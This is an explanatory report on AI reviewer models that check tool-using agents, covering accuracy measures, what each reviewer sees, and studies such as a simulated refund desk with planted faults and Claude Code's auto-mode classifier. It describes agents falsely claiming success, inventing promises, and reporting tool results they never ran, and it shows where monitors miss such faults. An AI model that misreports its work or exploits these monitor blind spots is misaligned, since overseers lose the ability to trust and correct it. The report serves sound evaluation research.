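# AI reviewer models for tool-using agents: what their verdicts establish and how accurate they are

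## Agents, tool calls and the models that review them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are software functions that do things like look up an order, send an email or move money. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect bank balances and customer records. Developers often have a second language model judge whether the agent acted correctly. Researchers call this second model a judge, a verifier or a grader; this report calls it a reviewer. Reviewers score agents in research benchmarks, supply rewards during training and, in some commercial products, approve or block actions before the agent takes them.

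### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, and the program around it turns that text into action. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this process as a loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a schema that specifies which inputs the tool accepts. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund amount or an order number. The program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which can then make another call. The loop continues until the model writes a final reply or stops for another reason, such as a length limit. Each call has an identifier so that the program can match results to requests, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

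The model receives a tool's schema and whatever the tool returns, but never the code behind it. The results are therefore the agent's only evidence of what its actions did. If a refund tool returned "ok" after queuing a payment that later failed, the agent would see only the "ok", and so would anyone who later read the record of the run.

That record, called the trajectory, contains the request, every tool call, every result and the final reply. The environment is the set of systems the agent acts on, and the environment state is what those systems contain, such as database rows or an account balance. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications. Only writes change the environment state, but a read can break a privacy rule and a communication can mislead the customer even when that state is correct.

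### Procedure, state and reply

An agent's run can therefore be right or wrong in three respects: whether the agent followed the required procedure, whether the environment ended in the state the task called for, and whether the claims in the agent's reply are true.

Agents often complete a task while violating some of its requirements. Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service and judges success mainly by the final contents of the database. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and domain, violated at least one further requirement, for instance by breaking company policy or misreporting data to the customer. Cao and colleagues call these runs "corrupt successes". The percentages depend largely on the accuracy of GPT-5, which reviewed the runs and was also one of the three models tested. The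 researchers read 131 cases by hand.

An agent can also claim success when the end state is wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that doesn't appear in the database. Advani calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 public runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It made up 45% of the failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani labelled the runs by matching phrases in the closing message, and these labels agreed with human ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200. A run can't be both a false success and a corrupt success, because corrupt success requires the right end state.

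### The refund on order A17

A small case makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk for testing reviewers, with seven tools and a written procedure for refunds. Suppose that a customer of such a desk asks for a refund on order A17, which cost $100. The policy for the item sets a 15% restocking fee, so the desk authorises $85. A correct run has six steps:

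1. The agent verifies the customer from their email address.
2. It looks up order A17 and gets back the item and the $100 total.
3. It reads the refund policy for that item and finds the 15% fee.
4. It checks eligibility, and the result authorises a refund of $85.
5. It calls the refund tool with two arguments, the order number A17 and the amount $85.
6. It replies to the customer that $85 is on its way.

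The seventh tool transfers the case to a human when the customer is not eligible. The refund tool checks only that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no greater than the order total. Mohammadi made it this permissive on purpose, reasoning that a real payments system would behave the same way. As a result, none of the four faulty runs below triggers an error.

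| Run | Procedure | Environment state | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | Right | Right: $85 back on A17 | True |
| $85 refund without the eligibility check | Wrong: step 4 is missing | Right | True |
| $100 refund, while the reply says $85 | Wrong: the amount exceeds the authorised sum | Wrong: $15 too much | False |
| Correct refund, with an invented promise in the reply | Right until the reply | Right | False: no courier is coming |
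| $85 refund on another customer's order | Wrong: one argument names the wrong order | Wrong: A17 has no refund, a stranger's order has one | False |

In the first faulty run, the agent calculates $85 from the order total and the fee, which happens to be the right amount, so nobody loses money. If the agent took the same shortcut on an order outside the refund window, it would pay out money the company does not owe, which is why the procedure requires the check.

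Anyone who compares the tool call with the reply can see the $100 refund, but the reply alone doesn't reveal it. The example is somewhat artificial and is better understood as a test of the reviewer than as a typical failure. Mohammadi created his version by editing a correct run and leaving the reply unchanged. When he had a real model (Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters) drive the agent for 60 episodes, all 20 replies that reported a refund gave the amount the agent had refunded.

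The invented promise, in one of Mohammadi's wordings, is that a courier will collect the item tomorrow morning. Here the database is perfect and the customer waits at home for nobody. In the last run, the agent calls the right tools in the right sequence for the right amount, and the company's total payout is correct to the dollar. A single argument is wrong. (Mohammadi's desk has a related case, in which a customer asks for a refund on an order that belongs to someone else and the agent should escalate.)

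### What a reviewer receives and returns

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic form of a reviewer as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing under judgment, such as a reply or a trajectory; C is the context that comes with it, such as instructions, a scoring guide or a model answer; and ŷ is the verdict. The database does not appear in this notation, so its contents can influence the verdict only as far as x or C reports them. You and colleagues list files, database records and live web pages among the things a passive reviewer cannot access. Some newer reviewers, however, can query the environment. A reviewer's view is the part of the trajectory and environment that it receives.

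Reviewers differ a good deal in what they are given and what they return. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reviewers, one prompt supplies an instruction and a trajectory and asks for TRUE or FALSE. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a reviewer that is given the question, the tool calls with their results, and the answer against one that is given only the question and the answer. Mohammadi's step-checking reviewer returns its reasoning, a decision on whether there is a fault, the first faulty step, the type of fault and a confidence rating. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviewer a request, the tool schemas and an agent's planned calls, but no results. The reviewer scores the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four measures: choice of tools, structure of the arguments, order of the calls and coverage of the request.

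A favourable verdict means different things for different reviewers. The better-informed reviewer in *AgentLTL* checks whether the tool results support every factual claim in the answer. It can say "yes" even when the agent has made a refund it shouldn't have. The reviewer in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares two trajectories and either picks the better one or declares them equal, but the better one may still be bad.

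### Three uses, before and after the act

Reviewer models are most commonly used for scoring. A benchmark may contain thousands of runs, and having people grade long runs is slow and expensive, which *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, gives as the reason many projects use model reviewers. Its own reviewer takes in a whole run at once, with up to hundreds of screenshots, and decides whether the agent made progress at each step. An isolated reviewer error changes an agent's score only slightly, but systematic errors can change how agents rank.

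You et al. report that developers also use reviewers' verdicts in training, both as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, and as filters on synthetic training data. Errors presumably do more damage in training than in scoring, because they affect how the agent later behaves. If the reviewer approves replies that promise a courier, training on its verdicts won't discourage those promises and may well reinforce them.

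The third use is approving live actions. Anthropic introduced "auto mode" for Claude Code, its programming agent, in March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, specifies that file reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and most other calls go through it. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same for most Claude apps (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an "Auto-review" mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production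 systems themselves.

Scoring and reward happen after the run is over. Live approval is pre-execution review, in which the reviewer decides on a proposed tool call before the program carries it out. A pre-execution reviewer can prevent harm, but it has to predict the call's effect. A reviewer working after the run can see the results, the reply and possibly the changed database, but it can no longer stop a payment.

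Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. At step 5 of the refund for order A17, a reviewer with the same inputs could notice a missing eligibility check, or a refund for an order other than the one the customer named. It could not tell whether the authorised amount was $100 or $85, because that amount appeared only in a tool result. It also could not catch the invented promise, which comes one step later. Anthropic concedes that its own system has a similar limit. When the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up.

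### From chat answers to actions

Model reviewers were first used to rate chatbot answers, not agents' actions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheaper substitute for human raters. They described three formats: comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading against a reference solution. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes over their 80 test questions, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. That result did much to make the method respectable. However, the study judged correctness by human preference, and the model had all the information the human raters had used.

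Even then the method did worse on questions with right and wrong answers. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, the number fell to 3.

Researchers soon applied the method to agents. Verma and colleagues trace this step to ToolLLM, which used ChatGPT to decide whether sequences of tool calls had succeeded and reported 87.1% agreement with people. Later benchmarks did much the same with newer models. Verma and colleagues object that such projects gave a single agreement figure from a small sample and did not vary task difficulty or whether a reference was available. More fundamentally, a chat answer is the whole of what a reviewer has to judge, but an agent's trajectory is a report of events in other systems, such as a refund in a payment system.

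Suppose a reviewer approves the agent's run on order A17, and we know what the reviewer could see and what instructions it had. We want to know how much more likely the approval makes it that the agent refunded exactly $85 on A17 and nothing on any other order, that it confirmed eligibility before paying, and that its reply contains nothing false. The answer may differ for each of these facts. A reviewer that sees only the request and the reply gets identical text from the correct run and the run without the eligibility check, so its approval cannot help us tell which of the two occurred.

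## What a reviewer is shown and how its accuracy is measured

A reviewer that reads only the request and the reply might flag the run without the eligibility check, but it would be just as likely to flag the correct run. A researcher who counts only flags on faulty runs would record a caught fault, so the catch rate alone doesn't reveal this problem. Several other common measures change with the mix of faulty and correct runs, even when the reviewer stays the same.

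### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a reviewer checks the records of 100 refund runs, 20 of them faulty. It flags 15 of the faulty runs and 8 of the 80 correct ones.

- The catch rate is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer flags: 15 of 20, or 75%. Papers also call it recall or sensitivity. The miss rate is the other 25%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that the reviewer flags: 8 of 80, or 10%. Specificity is one minus this rate.
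- Precision is the share of flags that fall on faulty runs: 15 of 23, or 65%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate: 2 × 0.65 × 0.75 / (0.65 + 0.75), or 0.70.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement with the true labels beyond what chance would produce: 0.62 here.

Kappa takes a little more work than the others. The reviewer is right about 87 of the 100 runs, since it catches 15 faults and passes 72 correct runs. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, because most runs are correct and the reviewer passes most runs. The formula is

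κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement, 0.87, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the reviewer flagged 23% of runs at random. That is 0.23 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.80, or 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Now suppose faults are rarer, and the desk still has 20 faulty runs but out of 400. If the reviewer flags the same share of faulty runs and of correct runs as before, it flags 15 faulty runs and 38 correct ones.

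| Measure | 20 faulty runs in 100 | 20 faulty runs in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 65% | 28% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Raw agreement | 87% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Precision has fallen by more than half, while raw agreement has risen slightly. A program that passed every run would catch no bad runs, but it would still reach 95% agreement on the larger set, which is higher than the reviewer's agreement.

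For this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.65 in both columns above). They have benchmarks in mind, where researchers use a reviewer to compare models. If a share x of an agent's runs is faulty, a reviewer with catch rate c and false-alarm rate f will on average flag a share

y = c·x + f·(1 − x)

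If a reviewer has the same catch rate c and false-alarm rate f for two agents, and their true fault rates differ by Δx, they will appear to differ by (c − f)·Δx. The multiplier c − f is J, so with a J of 0.65 a ten-point gap appears as 6.5 points. In one example, 8.3% of the samples contain a violation. One reviewer catches 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and another catches 57% with a rate of 8%. The first reviewer has the higher J, although the second has higher accuracy and F1.

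J is less suitable for a reviewer that approves refunds. J weights missed faults and false alarms equally, but a payment to the wrong customer may do much more harm than a needless delay.

The same equation shows how far a raw score can be from the true success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a reviewer that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With that reviewer, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 60%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%. Anyone who knows both error rates can solve for the true success rate. But the error rates are estimates too, and they may differ from one agent to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers publish both rates and J with confidence intervals, and justify any calibration they share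 across models.

Raw agreement can greatly overstate a reviewer's accuracy. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for testing agents that work with images, includes a reviewer that judges whether the simulated user behaved properly. A human annotator said yes for 90 of 100 runs. The reviewer agreed with the annotator on 77% of the runs, less than the 90% it would have reached by always saying yes, and its kappa was 0.14. *AgentLTL* reports 77.6% agreement between its own measure of whether an answer rests on the tool results and a model reviewer that reads those results. The reviewer accepted 6.4% of the answers and the measure accepted 20.9%. At those rates, the two would agree about 75% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.09.

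The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on which outcome the paper calls "positive". In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a positive is a successful run, so a recall of 95% would mean that the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of successful runs. It would not show how many faults the reviewer catches. Likewise, a "false positive" in *MM-ToolSandBox* is a failed run that the reviewer passed.

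### The argument from the view

All of these measures compare verdicts with labels and ignore what the reviewer had in front of it. Sometimes the view alone settles how well a reviewer can do. Write V(τ) for the view that the reviewer gets of a trajectory τ. Let τ be a faulty run and τ₀ the correct run that differs from it by one edit. If the verdict depends only on the view, and V(τ) = V(τ₀), then

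P(flag | τ) = P(flag | τ₀)

because the model receives the same input both times. Mohammadi makes this argument about reviewers that read only the request and the reply, but it applies to any view and to any model, however capable. On order A17, a reply-only reviewer's approval therefore leaves the odds between the correct run and the one without the eligibility check exactly where they were.

Mohammadi makes the argument measurable by pairing each faulty run with the correct run he made it from. Paired discrimination (Δ) is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer flags minus the share of the paired correct runs that it flags, and it ranges from −1 to +1. If a reviewer cannot detect a fault, its expected Δ for that fault is zero, whatever its catch rate.

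The argument holds only if the two views are identical, and with real agents they may not be. An agent that skipped the check might write "I've gone ahead and refunded you" where a more careful one writes "you are eligible for a refund". When Mohammadi had a model drive the agent, none of its 60 replies matched the scripted replies word for word. Such differences can help a reviewer detect a fault it never sees directly, but only to the extent that replies from faulty and correct runs differ. If the two distributions of replies overlap by 90%, a reviewer can flag replies from faulty runs at most ten percentage points more often than replies from correct ones.

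The verdict must also depend only on the view. A reviewer that can query the database, remembers earlier cases, or sees a revealing file name does not meet this condition. But whatever the reviewer retrieves becomes part of its view, and the argument applies again to the larger view. The orders table shows the same $85 refund in the run without the eligibility check as in the correct run, so a query would help only if the desk also kept a log of eligibility checks.

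A reviewer model that samples its output can, by chance, flag one run in a matching pair and pass the other, so the verdicts on the two runs are equal only on average.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested a related case on much stronger models and found that an execution record can be enough to detect a failure but not to locate where it began. Its synthetic workflows update one record and then verify the result, with an error planted at one of nine components so that the update lands on the wrong record. When the execution record kept only generic fields such as event types, tool names and statuses, five models still detected failures almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 0.995, but identified the step where the error began at most 0.5% of the time. With the full execution record, they identified that step between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the model.

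They also built pairs of cases with byte-identical inputs but errors that began at different steps. The only defensible answer for these cases is that the evidence is insufficient, and the prompt allowed that answer. On the more detailed of these inputs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin for the error in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first lowered the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't change it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. It also increased the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer from 24% to 34%. A definite verdict is thus poor evidence that the reviewer was shown enough to determine the answer, and many reviewers have to choose between pass and fail with no option to abstain.

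A reviewer may have the evidence and still not use it. Advani asked five models to judge runs from τ²-bench, some of which ended with a false claim of success. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a reviewer gives a random faulty run a higher suspicion score than a random correct run, where 0.5 is chance. He tried five prompts, including one that supplied the whole trajectory and one that removed the agent's closing message. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, and adding the benchmark's task specification did not help. A simple classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the text contained more usable signal than the reviewers picked up. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because the classifier learned from examples and they did not. They were also models from 2025 or earlier.

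### A test with planted faults

Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* study tests these ideas most directly. It uses the simulated support desk from the A17 example, with a fixed script playing the agent. The script handles six kinds of request: refunds at full price, refunds with a restocking fee, and four kinds that the agent should escalate to a human (an expired refund window, a non-refundable item, another customer's order, and an order already refunded). An automated test confirms that every scripted run follows the rules and ends in the right outcome.

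A program makes each faulty run by changing one thing in the script's list of calls and replaying the list in a fresh copy of the environment. An invented item code therefore produces a real lookup error, and nobody has to write tool results by hand or label runs afterwards. The 400 trajectories consist of 100 correct runs and 50 faulty runs for each of six fault types.

Mohammadi compared five reviewers, one a rule-checking program and four based on language models. The first language-model reviewer used Qwen2.5 14B and read only the request and the reply. The second used the same model but read every step, with an instruction to check each one. The third used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with the same step-checking prompt, and the fourth took a majority vote over three samples from the second. The table gives the share of faults that the first two language-model reviewers caught, with paired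 discrimination in brackets.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only reviewer | Step-checking reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented item code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
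| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| Correct runs flagged | – | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only reviewer flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in the first four rows, although it had no information about the faults. Its verdict, confidence and written reasoning were the same for the faulty run and the correct one in all 151 pairs where both had a verdict. Its catch rate here therefore measures how readily it flags a given kind of reply. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer cases. The catch rate is high for unauthorised amounts because the program can plant them only where there is a restocking fee, but low for redundant lookups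 because the program plants those in every kind of case, including escalations.

For unauthorised amounts, subtracting the overall false-alarm rate of 33% from the 76% flag rate gives an apparent J of 0.43, although the reviewer could not detect the fault. J falls to zero only when the faulty runs are compared with matching correct runs.

Sorting the faults by severity doesn't solve the problem either. The reply-only reviewer flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missed escalation, against 45% of those that left the outcome intact. This difference doesn't establish that the reviewer could partly detect the consequences, because 55 of its 105 flags on the first group were on runs whose replies were the same as in the correct version. Paired discrimination was +0.39 for the first group and +0.05 for the second, and all of it came from the two fault types that change the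 reply.

The step-checker flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. Excluding early stops, where the fault is an action the agent never took, it named the right step for all 209 faults it caught. But it named the wrong kind of fault in 74 of its 257 detections. In 75 of the faulty runs, the refund did not match the unedited reply, which gave the checker an extra clue that real runs may lack.

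The rule-checking program raised no false alarms and caught every fault of four types, but none of the other two types. None of its eight rules specifies the order of tool calls or checks the reply. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence, and it caught all 50 redundant lookups. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

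### What the reviewer is told to do

The two 14B reviewers differ in both their instructions and what they were shown, so the table above cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Mohammadi therefore ran the same model with all four combinations of instructions and view, after publishing his predictions. This time he obtained verdicts on every fault's correct twin, 141 correct runs in total.

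| The model reads | The model must | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, invented promise | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.14 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.18 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.26 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.18 | 0% |

For faults that leave the reply unchanged, the steps are indispensable. Telling a model to check steps that it cannot see achieves nothing, as the argument from the view predicts. (The −0.01 comes from a single pair out of 200 in which identical inputs got different verdicts, a sign of slight randomness in the software that runs the model.)

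The instruction also affects whether the model flags a fault, but only for some faults. When the model could read every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that lacked the eligibility check or had the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented item codes and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. The last two faults do not harm the customer in this simulation, so a model judging whether the reply resolves the case might reasonably ignore them, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

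A reviewer's instructions also limit what it can report. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the built-in reviewer of their own company's food-ordering agent. The reviewer scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised its service. In one batch of 100 conversations, human readers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic gate flagged none.

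The reviewer had noticed many such problems. Over a corpus of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 free-text notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts and recorded 113 of them under "brand voice", the loosest of its three categories. None of the notes triggered the gate, because the developers had connected it to crashes and a few fixed tests, not to the reviewer's scores. This is a small study that a company ran on its own product, and its catch rates probably don't carry over to other systems. But it shows that a low catch rate can come from the scoring form or the surrounding software, and a more capable model would not have fixed either. The study also shows a limit to correcting raw scores, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a gate that never flags anything gives no signal for estimating the true defect rate.

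### Where checking every step fell short

The step-checker missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to rely on it. It had the whole trajectory, and its instructions listed unsupported claims among the faults to look for and included the rule that a reply must assert only what the tool results support.

One of these replies ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appears anywhere in the run. The model went through the six steps, found each correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 39 of the 41 misses, the model mentioned the reply in its written reasoning, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. The replies contained only four different promises. The model caught the one about a voucher all 8 times but caught the other three only once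 in 42 attempts combined, so a different set of sentences might have given a very different catch rate. Mohammadi did not try a separate prompt that only compares the reply with the tool results.

The smaller reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Its catch rate was 99%, and its F1 was 0.85, slightly below the 0.86 it would have earned by flagging every run, since three quarters of the test set is faulty. Its paired discrimination was −0.01. When it flagged a faulty run, it named the right step in 222 of 297 cases, so it could often locate a fault even though its verdicts did not separate faulty runs from correct ones. Because only one prompt was used, the results don't show whether the model's size or the prompt's wording caused the poor verdicts.

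Taking a majority vote of three samples did not help. It caught 84% of all faults, compared with 86% for a single pass, and took 30 seconds per run instead of 10. A vote can correct only errors that vary from sample to sample, and all three samples missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed. Flagging a run when at least one sample reported a fault would have raised the catch rate on invented promises from the majority vote's 16% to 36%, with false alarms on 2% of correct runs, but Mohammadi thought of this rule only after seeing the votes.

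A reviewer's catch rates can also change when its model and prompt stay the same. The first runs took place in August 2026 on one version of Ollama, a program for running language models locally, and the four-way comparison took place in October on a newer version. Both used the same model weights and prompt, and the model was set to pick its most likely output each time. The output format differed slightly, but a rerun with the old format gave identical decisions. The reply-only reviewer still changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, and its catch rates on faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Its paired discrimination on those faults was zero both times. The step-checker changed only 8 verdicts. A measured catch rate may therefore no longer describe a company's reviewer after a software update, even if the company has changed nothing else.

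These results all come from runs with one planted fault each. In Mohammadi's 60 episodes with Qwen2.5 14B as the agent, the rule checker and an outcome check found 13 faulty episodes. All 13 were early stops, mostly in cases that the agent should have escalated. The step-checker, which had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in the October session, flagged 6 of these 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that reads like a resolution, whereas the planted stops all end with the same holding message.

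The reply-only reviewer caught more of the failures in this sample, 11 of 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that the checks had passed, while the step-checker flagged 4. The sample is too small to rank the two reviewers. The labels are also incomplete, because the rules cannot recognise redundant lookups or invented promises. In addition, the same model served as both agent and reviewer.

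The study also tested only two small models from 2024, in one environment. Larger and newer reviewers might well catch the promises about couriers and subscriptions, and the 14B model may have caught the planted steps partly because the runs are short and regular. The zero score for reply-only reviewers on faults that leave the reply unchanged does carry over to other models, because it follows from what those reviewers are shown.

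### Precision when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test set are faulty. A working refund desk would hopefully do better, and he recalculates precision for one where 5% of runs are faulty. If p is the share of faulty runs, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

If 500 of 10,000 runs are faulty, the step-checker, which catches 85.7% of faults overall, would flag about 428 of them. At its observed false-alarm rate of zero, it would flag none of the 9,500 correct runs, so its precision would be 1.00.

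The step-checker raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A reviewer with that rate would have about one chance in forty of raising no false alarms in 100 correct runs. At that rate, the step-checker would also flag about 344 correct runs, and its precision would be 0.55. The test result is therefore compatible both with flags that are always right and with flags that are wrong almost half the time. Mohammadi says that 100 correct runs are too few to certify a reviewer for live use.

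The reply-only reviewer would flag about 307 of the faulty runs and 3,135 of the correct ones. Its precision is 0.09, so staff who followed up its flags would find about ten correct runs for every faulty one. To find faults that don't show in the reply, they would do just as well picking at random among runs with similar replies.

Precision describes only the runs a reviewer flags, and a company that uses a reviewer to approve actions will care at least as much about the runs that pass. In this example, the step-checker approves about 72 faulty runs and 9,500 correct ones, so the chance that a run is faulty falls from 5% before review to roughly 0.7% after approval. The 0.7% figure assumes the agent makes the six types of fault equally often, as in the test set. If all its faults were invented promises, the step-checker would catch 18% of them, and 4.1% of the approved runs would be faulty.

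## What reviewers can establish about tool calls and their arguments

Reviewers catch some faults much more often than others, partly because different faults require different evidence. A reviewer needs only a list of the desk's tools to see that a call names a tool that doesn't exist. To see that a refund should have been $85 instead of $100, a reviewer needs the refund policy and the order record. To know that the customer received the money, someone has to check the payment system.

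### One refund, four questions

At step 5 of the run on order A17, the agent makes this call:

refund(order = "A17", amount = 85)

| Question | Evidence that answers it | For this call |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool exist, and do the arguments fit its schema? | The tool list and the schema, which ordinary code can compare with the call | The desk has a refund tool that takes an order number and a positive amount |
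| Does each value come from the request or an earlier result? | The trajectory | The customer named A17, and the eligibility check returned $85 |
| Is each value right, and were the preconditions met? | The company's policy and the environment state before the call | A17 cost $100, the policy sets a 15% fee, and nobody has refunded the order yet |
| Did the call have its intended effect? | The environment state after the call | The payment system shows $85 returned on A17 and no other change |

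A call can pass one of these checks and fail the next. A $100 refund on A17 fits the schema, and the amount has a source in the trajectory, the order total that the agent looked up at step 2. The refund is wrong only because of the restocking fee.

A careful agent looks up the relevant policy and records before acting, so the trajectory often contains copies of them. A reviewer can use those copies to judge whether $85 is right, if they are complete and still current. If the agent skipped the lookup, the reviewer doesn't have that evidence either.

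### Names, types and required arguments

A schema check is a short program that compares a call with the tool's definition. It confirms that the tool is on the list of available tools, that every required argument is present, and that each value has the right type and falls within any permitted range. It would reject a refund call with no amount, or one with the amount written as "eighty-five".

Agents sometimes call tools with the wrong argument names. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The prompt did not list the argument names, and some agents wrote "duration" where the calendar tool expected "duration_minutes". The tool's validation caught these errors without a reviewer model.

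Code can also establish whether a call ran at all. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, Gurram's agents reported tool results without having executed any calls. The main cause was that the surrounding program ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same output contained a tool call that had not run yet. A program can detect this by comparing the reply with the execution log, but a reviewer that reads only the reply may find the reported results plausible.

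Schema checks cannot establish whether the agent chose suitable tools. A well-formed call that transfers the A17 customer to a human passes every check, even though the customer is entitled to a refund. To judge the choice of tool, a reviewer has to interpret the request or compare the call with a reference trace.

### AgentJudgeBench

AgentJudgeBench, which Verma and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow published in August 2026, measures how well reviewers judge the tools, argument names and order of planned calls. It contains 3,808 synthetic workflows from 15 business domains. Each workflow offers 8 to 19 tools, and its reference trace has 2 to 5 calls.

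The workflows have six dependency shapes. In a linear workflow, the calls form a single chain. A fan-out branches into parallel calls, a fan-in combines the results of several calls, and a diamond does both. The other two include an optional extra lookup or a repeated step.

Each workflow has easy, medium and hard versions of the user's request. The harder versions are vaguer, but the tools and the reference trace stay the same. Five models, ranging from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote a plan for each version. Six reviewers then scored each plan twice, once with the reference trace and once without, which produced 321,648 pairs of evaluations. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS.

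A program also scores every plan against the reference trace, on the same four measures as the reviewers:

- **Tool choice** starts at 1 and loses the number of missing and superfluous tools divided by the number of expected calls. It cannot fall below 0.
- **Argument structure** is an average over the planned calls. A call earns 1 if its argument names match the reference, 0.5 if it only adds extra names, and 0 if it lacks an expected name or uses a tool that the reference does not.
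- **Order** is the share of positions in the reference trace at which the plan calls the same tool.
- **Coverage** is the share of expected tools that appear anywhere in the plan.

If p is the program's score on one measure and ℓ is the reviewer's (0, 0.5 or 1), their match is

μ = 1 − |p − ℓ|

Alignment is the average of μ over the four measures and all the plans, as a percentage.

Suppose the A17 run were a plan in this benchmark, with five expected calls. A plan without the eligibility check would score 0.8 for tool choice, 1 for argument structure, 0.6 for order and 0.8 for coverage. A reviewer that did not detect the omission and gave the plan 1 on all four measures would still have 80% alignment.

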